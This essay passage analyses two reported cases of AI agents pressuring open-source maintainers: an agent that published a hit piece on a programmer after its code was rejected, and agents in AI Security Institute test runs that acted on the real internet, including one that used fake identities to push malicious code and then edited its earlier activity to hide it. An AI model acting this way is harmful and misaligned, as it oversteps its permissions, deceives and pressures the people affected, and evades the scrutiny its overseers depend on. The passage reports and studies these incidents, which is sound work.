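Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence that an agent was at work is its timetable. A third post on The Shamblog reports that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But a person could have given it instructions before or during that time. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that it would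 also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

If the agent did act alone, the attack could have been a way to get its code accepted. Shambaugh reads it that way, and the link under the rejected code supports that reading. But it was a poor way to do so. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, yet the maintainers still didn't accept the code. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. An agent that only wanted to contribute code could have moved on to another project.

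Imitation explains the agent's tone better. Open-source contributors sometimes accuse maintainers who reject their work of gatekeeping, and the agent wrote much as an angry contributor might. Shambaugh suggests that it could have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity as a helpful coder. The operator is still partly responsible for giving the agent a combative personality and a blog, and for telling it to respond on its own.

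These explanations can all be partly true. The agent probably imitated an offended programmer because its personality file encouraged it to, and the post also put pressure on Shambaugh. The agent showed little sign of a lasting desire for revenge, since it apologised and didn't attack anyone else. But it left the post online after apologising. Without its private records, nobody can tell whether it would have written the post if it had known the decision was final.

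### Fake identities at AISI

Another maintainer came under pressure in July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

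In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

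This was almost certainly a means to an end. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its task, and reports no attempt to hurt the maintainer for refusing. MJ Rathbun had reacted in nearly the opposite way, by publicly attacking the person who said no. An agent needs an audience to punish someone or shame them into changing their mind, but it has to avoid attention if it is trying to sneak something past them.

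Imitation may have affected the AI's methods, since human hackers also use fake identities to gain maintainers' trust. But nothing in AISI's account suggests that the AI was imitating anger.

AISI contributed to the behaviour without ordering it. It had given the agents internet access, switched off some safety filters and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

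It is also uncertain whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the agent thought that everyone involved was part of the test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Either way, an agent that apparently had nothing against the maintainer put the same pressure on him or her.
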